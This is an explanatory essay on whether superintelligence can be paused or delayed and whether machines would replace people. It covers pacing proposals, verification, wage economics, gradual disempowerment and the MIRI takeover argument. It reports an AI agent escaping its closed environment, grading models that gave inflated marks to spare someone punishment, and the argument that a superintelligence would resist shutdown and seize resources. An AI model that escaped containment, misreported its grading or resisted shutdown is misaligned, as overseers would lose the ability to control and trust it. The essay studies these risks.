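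If expectations changed, that spending could fall quickly. But the historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power systems, found that technologies gain what he called momentum. People can shape a young technology fairly easily, but it becomes harder to redirect once it has factories, customers and careers built around it. With hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres, AI already has a lot of momentum, and although people can still choose to stop, this gets harder every year.

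### What past restraint achieved

**Human cloning** is the most complete success. Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned person, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. But few people had a strong reason to break these bans. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a human clone would take about twenty years to grow up and would give its makers no obvious advantage. A single violation of an AI ban could also matter far more than the birth of one cloned child, because it could produce a superintelligence.

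Nuclear weapons are a harder test because many governments wanted them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. In 2025 only nine did. South Africa had dismantled its small arsenal, and the world's total had fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Treaties, inspections and alliances slowed the spread of these weapons, but they did not prevent their invention or persuade the main nuclear powers to give them up. Inspectors also had physical evidence to look for, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to make, and seismographs can detect a test explosion. Advanced AI chips are also hard to make, but they have many ordinary uses, and a thief can copy a finished model without removing anything.

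**Ozone-depleting chemicals** show that the whole world can agree to give up a profitable product. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have phased out about 99 per cent of these chemicals. It helped that manufacturers could develop substitutes and that the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. When emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, began to rise again, scientists detected the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Narrower AI could replace superintelligence in many uses, such as diagnosing illness, but not for a government that wants to be ahead of its rivals. Air samples also can't reveal a secret training run.

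The incentives to build superintelligence look most like those to build nuclear weapons, which people began to limit only after the weapons existed. Waiting that long would be much riskier with superintelligence, because people might be unable to control the first one.

### From a call for a ban to a yardstick

In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. The short statement leaves open how to enforce the prohibition.

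In 2026, companies that build AI also began to ask for limits. In June, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown if necessary (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). Employees of several leading companies also asked for government help in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing is milder than pausing. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car. Mowshowitz thinks most of the signers still want AI to bring better medicine and science.

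Governments have done much less. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. It provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding". Days later, he rejected calls for cooperation with China (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The accord therefore has no penalty and does not include a second country, the two things that would change a race between countries.

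Christiano called in November for a pause in improving the algorithms behind the leading models. He thinks superintelligence has about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year at the current pace, and he wants the pause to last until developers are better at securing their models and making them pursue the goals people intend. He wants to pause early mainly because, if a company builds a very powerful system and only then holds it back, someone may steal the system or the methods behind it and be less careful with them.

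Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Both agreed, however, that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence may require a global treaty.

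#### The OpenAI proposal

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2023, they and a third person had called superintelligence very hard to stop. The two positions are compatible, because a company can refuse to build something and still doubt that it can stop others.

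Under their proposal, AI companies would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that its proposers did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

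OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed environment. This shows that a leading company can pause voluntarily. But OpenAI wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is why it wants rules that apply to its rivals too.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested how to measure the limits. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported his plan a week earlier. It would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), together with other measurements. Companies would agree not to train any model that scored below a certain level, and they would lower that level only after people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

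### Why limits weaken

Limits on training compute are easier to define, but they weaken as algorithms improve. Suppose governments ban training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and better methods triple what developers can achieve with each operation every year. After three years, a legal run could produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 operations when the ban began. To stop legal models from becoming more capable, governments would have to cut the limit to a third every year, and they would eventually be regulating ordinary computers.

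Perplexity partly solves this problem, because a better algorithm lowers a model's perplexity even without extra compute. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it a much better measure than compute alone. But perplexity measures only pre-training, and developers can also improve a model afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

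In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to OpenAI on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he worried about using perplexity as the limit. Companies that could no longer improve pre-training would have reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which has its own safety problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

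*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could cheat. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter. Its perplexity would then be infinite, so it would pass the test. An auditor would catch this trick, but there are probably subtler ones. It might also be unclear what counts as cheating if a company changed how its models divide text into tokens or trained them to do something other than predict the next token.

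They also worry about methods that companies discover during a pause but do not yet use. Suppose a limit keeps AI from improving for a year while researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the limit ends, developers use all of them at once, and AI is back on the old trend three months later. It has made 15 months of progress in three, five times the normal pace, when people most need time to react.

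Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. The year of delay is worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good, and the limit might never end all at once. They would prefer to restrict algorithmic research too, which would prevent the build-up but be much harder to check.

### What verification would need

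Anthropic has written that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" and that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It continues to build more capable models because a pause by one company would mostly change which company is ahead. A player in the second version of the game behaves the same way when it cannot see what the others are doing.

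According to Anthropic, a credible pause requires well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others have stopped. They also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors checked the destruction of missiles, as evidence that rivals can verify such agreements. But the methods and trust took decades to build, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

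Inspectors would probably find it easiest to track the chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a data centre that uses 100 megawatts is hard to hide from its electricity supplier. Inspectors would find it harder to tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, because the same chips can do both, and they would need records that companies guard closely. Research is harder still to monitor, since a better algorithm may exist only in a few pages of notes. If AI could keep improving itself on a fixed number of chips, counting chips would not be enough.

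Some of this information is becoming available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the figures. This would help monitor companies that cooperate, but it could not reveal a secret project elsewhere.

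Verification does not have to be perfect. If inspectors catch cheating within three months, the cheater gains at most about three months of progress, and the others can respond. But if AI research has already become five times faster, the cheater could gain 15 months of progress at the old pace in that time. Inspections can therefore be slower under an agreement made before a large acceleration than under one made during it.

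### Delay and permanent prevention

Most of these proposals would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it for good. The Statement on Superintelligence has conditions for ending the ban, and OpenAI's limits are meant to change. Kokotajlo's "Plan A" is a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. He discusses it in a July 2026 podcast episode presented by Rodriguez and Cox. Even under this plan, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

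Preventing superintelligence permanently is much harder than delaying it. If an agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, it has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty. At 1 per cent a year, it would probably last fifty years but almost certainly not a thousand.

A ban could last indefinitely if its yearly risk of collapse kept falling, perhaps because people came to regard building superintelligence much as they now regard cloning a person. If the risk were 5 per cent a year for the first decade and halved each decade after that, the ban would have about a 36 per cent chance of never collapsing. But cheaper chips and better algorithms would raise the risk, since each year more people would be able to break the ban.

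A temporary delay would give researchers time to learn how dangerous superintelligence is, which could affect whether people later build it. If they found convincing evidence that the chance of disaster was high, more governments would prefer restraint, and a temporary agreement might become a lasting one. If they found that the chance was low, or learned how to make it low, the main reason for restraint would disappear and somebody would probably build superintelligence.

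## If machines surpass people, must they replace them?

Even if somebody builds a superintelligence, people may still find work, because employers don't always hire whoever is best at a job. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still pays the secretary to type, because typing would take time away from surgery.

### Would people still find work?

Economists say that the secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, because he gives up less valuable work to do it than the surgeon would. Even someone who is worse than AI at everything can have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but that work may be worth very little.

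Suppose one copy of an AI model provides 50 units of care an hour and a person provides 5. If the copy costs 1 dollar an hour to run, each unit costs 2 cents, so nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour. The person can still find work, but would earn at most a dollar for ten hours, a third of the World Bank's poverty line of 3 dollars a day.

Now suppose that compute is so scarce that engineering companies will pay 1,000 dollars for an hour of the same copy's time. A unit of machine care then costs 20 dollars, and the person can earn up to 100 dollars an hour, because ten hours of human care free the copy for an hour of engineering worth 1,000 dollars. The AI is ten times better at care in both cases, and only the price of its time has changed.

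Noah Smith relies on this reasoning in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post that he republished in 2026. He argues that nearly everyone could have well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. He thinks cheaper compute would not change this because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI. But the price of AI's time also depends on supply. If anyone can add another copy for $1 an hour, competition will push the price towards $1, however valuable AI's best use is.

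Smith accepts that his argument needs a limit on AI that does not also limit people. Chip factories might provide that limit, since the cost of building a factory has doubled about every four years. Energy and land would not, because people need them too, and AI's owners could outbid other people for them. Something similar happened to horses, which could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960.

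A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes the same point about the resources that keep a person alive. If those resources could produce more AI labour instead, comparative advantage would protect people only in theory. If the copy costs 1 dollar an hour, 24 dollars buys a full day of its time, in which it provides 1,200 units of care. A person who lives on 24 dollars a day and works for ten hours provides 50 units. Smith expects governments to tax AI's owners or limit data centres before people starve. People have a better chance than horses did because they vote and own property.

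#### What economic models predict

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work and compute keeps growing. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck that must expand for the economy to keep growing, while other work, such as live performance, need not expand. In the model, AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage, because a fixed number of people can't keep up with a growing economy. Wages settle at or below the value of the compute needed to replace the worker, as in the care example.

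Labour's share of national income then falls towards zero. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second. If replacing one person takes 10^15 operations per second, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain, replacing all 8 billion people would take 8,000 times today's capacity. If capacity doubled every year, it would reach that level in 13 years. Ten years after that, wages could make up at most about 0.1 per cent of income.

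Yet total wages need not fall below their level before AI. If they did, some workers could set up their own economy without AI and earn what they did before. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if these workers also need scarce resources such as land, which the AI economy might buy up. The argument also concerns only total wages, so someone whose last scarce skill becomes automatable may still suffer a sudden pay cut.

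*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds that wages can rise while labour's share falls. In its model, AI lowers wages only if it substitutes for workers more closely than existing estimates suggest. But AI that could do a whole job would be a much closer substitute than earlier machines that did parts of one. Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic, estimating a 33 per cent chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 67 per cent chance within a century, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

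People can live without wages if they own enough or if others support them, but cheap goods alone may not help much. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) explains that the money people save on automated goods can drive up the price of whatever stays scarce. Suppose tenants spend 70 per cent of their income on goods and 30 per cent on rent. If goods become so cheap that they take only 20 per cent, and tenants use the savings to bid for the same homes, rents rise to 80 per cent of income and nobody is better housed. Landlords gain, so people's standard of living would depend heavily on who owned the land, energy and chips.

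### Could people lose power gradually?

People's ownership and political influence may weaken once nobody needs human workers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over civilisation to machines.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the process that might lead there gradual disempowerment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

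1. AI becomes a better or cheaper alternative to people in jobs, government, culture and even companionship.
2. Organisations that keep people in these roles lose to competitors that don't, so people hand over more and more.
3. States and companies have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As that need shrinks, so does the pressure to serve them.
4. Each loss makes the others worse. People with less economic power, for example, have less influence over the government that could protect their income.
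5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process.

Machines could replace people without any AI system planning it. Restrepo's model shows how this might begin, since a government that got nearly all its revenue from data centres would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson of Forethought asks who would receive the income that workers lose. He points out that people own the companies and chips, and could have AI invest the profits for them. If AI systems earned wages of their own, governments could tax them. He thinks the most convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either rely on misaligned AI, which doesn't pursue the goals people intend, or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that either of these is ten times as likely as all humans losing power despite well-aligned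 AI.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that ownership is enough. In an interview with Wiblin, he notes that the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once had absolute power and became figureheads. But English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled abroad in 1688. Kings and aristocrats also lost out to other people, who had ambitions of their own. To displace its owners in the same way, AI would need aims that differ from theirs, which is Davidson's point.

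Davidson's objection seems right about humanity as a whole, but it offers little comfort to most people. If a few dozen people controlled all the AI, everyone else would still have lost their power.

Kulveit argues in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that taxing AI and sharing the money to prevent this would only shift the burden to the state, which also depends less on people than it used to. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down. People who feel threatened organise and fight back, and he thinks merely expecting superintelligence could cause major conflict. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but resistance could still fail because strikes work only while employers need the strikers.

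Some early evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make their moral judgements for them or take over decisions that should reflect their values. The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent romantic messages written by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

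In a separate set of conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of users giving feedback may have changed. Users also rated the conversations with such cases more highly than average. The study suggests that customers' preferences won't reliably keep institutions under human control, though it doesn't show that people are losing that control.

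### The argument that AI would take over

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect something much faster and worse. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as claiming that life on Earth will end if AI companies succeed in building AI that is smarter than humans at everything. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay from the research institute where both work, gives the reasoning in more detail:

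1. AI progress won't stop at the human level, so human-level AI will probably lead quickly to superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult projects require it. The chess program Stockfish needs no human-like desires to change its plans whenever an opponent blocks them and keep trying to win.
3. Its goals will differ from the ones its developers intended. Training rewards behaviour, and developers can't check which goals produced that behaviour.
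4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. A superintelligence would therefore resist attempts to switch it off and would compete with people for resources.
5. It would win, and most of the goals it might have would leave no room for people.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively. If extinction depends on five steps, each has to be about 98 per cent likely, given the ones before, for the overall chance to reach 90 per cent.

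The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks that confidence is unjustified. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he gives 1 to 40 per cent as an example of a high but not extreme risk of AI takeover. He asks how anyone can be so sure that all safety work will be insufficient, including work aided by AI nearly as capable as people. Another commenter asks why anyone should be confident that it will be *sufficient*. Both questions are reasonable. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify drastic precautions, but the claim that machines will inevitably replace people requires something close to MIRI's certainty.

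Whether superintelligence would replace people depends heavily on how suddenly it arrives. Clara Collier, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's scenario requires a radical break between the first human-level AI and earlier systems. If progress is more gradual, developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. MIRI answers that many of the relevant problems don't appear in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on the first critical try.

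Critics have also questioned whether a capable AI must want anything. *Book Review* argues that the book never establishes that it must, but the reviewer later cited an Anthropic experiment as a sign that AIs might be starting to want things. Models grading transcripts gave good marks about 74 per cent of the time after learning that bad marks would get the transcripts' author punished, but only 3 per cent of the time when good marks would bring the punishment. The models were apparently pursuing an outcome beyond accurate grading, though sparing someone from punishment is very different from seeking power.

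The last step of the argument, that people would go extinct if machines defeated them, is also open to doubt. Transformer's *Book Review* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for not explaining why people keep monkeys around when getting rid of them might serve human aims better. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since about 60 per cent of primate species are threatened with extinction, largely because people want the land they live on.

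A superintelligence that spread through the solar system would have less need of our land. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so such a system would give up almost nothing by leaving it alone. But this would help people only if the system cared about them at least a little.

### Could people keep up?

People might avoid displacement by making themselves more capable, but existing methods are weak. Stimulants such as modafinil bring healthy adults small improvements at best. An extra year of schooling adds roughly 1 to 5 IQ points, according to a 2018 analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob. Parents who use IVF could also choose embryos by their genes. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that picking the best of ten embryos with the genetic predictors of the time would add about 2.5 IQ points. Better predictors could make that gain several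 times larger, but the children would still have to grow up while AI kept improving.

**Brain implants** can already restore lost abilities, but none has yet made a healthy person substantially more intelligent. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had communicated at 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, though about one word in four was wrong. The following year, a team at the University of California, Davis, reached about 97 per cent accuracy with another patient. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had implanted its device in about twenty people by early 2026. Each device has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain.

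A better connection to a computer also wouldn't make the brain any faster. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. In chess, such teams could once beat the best programs, but the programs improved until a human partner had little to add. Merging with machines might therefore keep people involved for a while, even if their biological part became unimportant.

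**Brain emulation** would remove that limit by running the whole mind on a computer, but it is much further away. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. In the same year, a team from Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took 1,400 terabytes. At that rate a whole brain would take about 1.7 billion terabytes. A wiring map also leaves out much of how the neurons behave. Superintelligence might solve these problems, but by then machines would already have surpassed people.

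#### Would the emulation be you?

Suppose a machine destroys your brain while scanning it, and an emulation then wakes up with all your memories. You have survived if a person is a pattern of memories and character, but if a person is a living organism, you have died and the emulation is a close copy of you.

A scan that leaves the brain intact makes the first answer harder to accept. You and the emulation would both be awake, and you probably wouldn't agree to die just because the emulation would carry on. Chalmers considers gradual replacement safer. If surgeons replaced 1 per cent of your neurons each month and you stayed conscious throughout, no month would be the obvious one in which you ceased to exist. But that doesn't prove you would survive, because a person might also fade away gradually.

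The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that you should care whether somebody continues your memories, plans and character, not whether that person is you. An emulation could continue them. Asking the emulation whether it is you can't settle the question, because it would remember being you either way. If an emulation is a different person, a society in which everyone chose to upload would still have replaced itself.

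### Should people welcome machine successors?

Some people think replacement would be good. In a 2023 talk, Sutton asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient, and urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it. He told Patel that people can choose to see intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and take pride in them, much as Moravec did. He compared shaping their values to raising children, whom parents can guide but not fully control.

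Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, sets a stricter condition. He uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He expects a reckless race to produce an unworthy successor, so he favours international coordination.

The best argument for this position is that nothing about neurons makes them uniquely valuable. If experience, knowledge or kindness matters, it should matter whatever the mind is made of, and minds with much more of it than ours may be possible. Someone who thinks humanity should remain in its present form forever has to explain why our species, which evolved from others, should be the last.

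But a successor might feel nothing, since a system can be superintelligent without being conscious. Bostrom described a civilisation of technological marvels with nobody left to enjoy them as "a Disneyland without children". Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assessed AI systems against leading scientific theories of consciousness. They found that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was.

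This uncertainty is a strong reason to wait, even for someone who cares only about how much value the future contains. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of a thousand years would take up about a millionth of that time. Waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of an empty future by more than about one in a million. Bostrom made a similar calculation about existential risk in 2003.

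People alive now also have claims. Most want to go on living, and many want their children and grandchildren to do so too. A more valuable mind would have no right to take your life, just as a happier family has no right to take your house. The comparison with children supports this objection, because people usually choose to become parents, and good children don't push their parents aside. Most people have not chosen to have machine successors, and a few developers can't consent for them.

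If machines turned out to be conscious, Sutton would be right that keeping them subservient needs a justification. They might deserve legal protection or some independence, but people can grant both without giving them control of the whole world.

The claims of living people would be a much weaker objection to a slow and voluntary change. If people freely chose over many generations to have fewer children or to become emulations, nobody would have taken anything from them. It would still matter whether the minds that came after them could feel anything.
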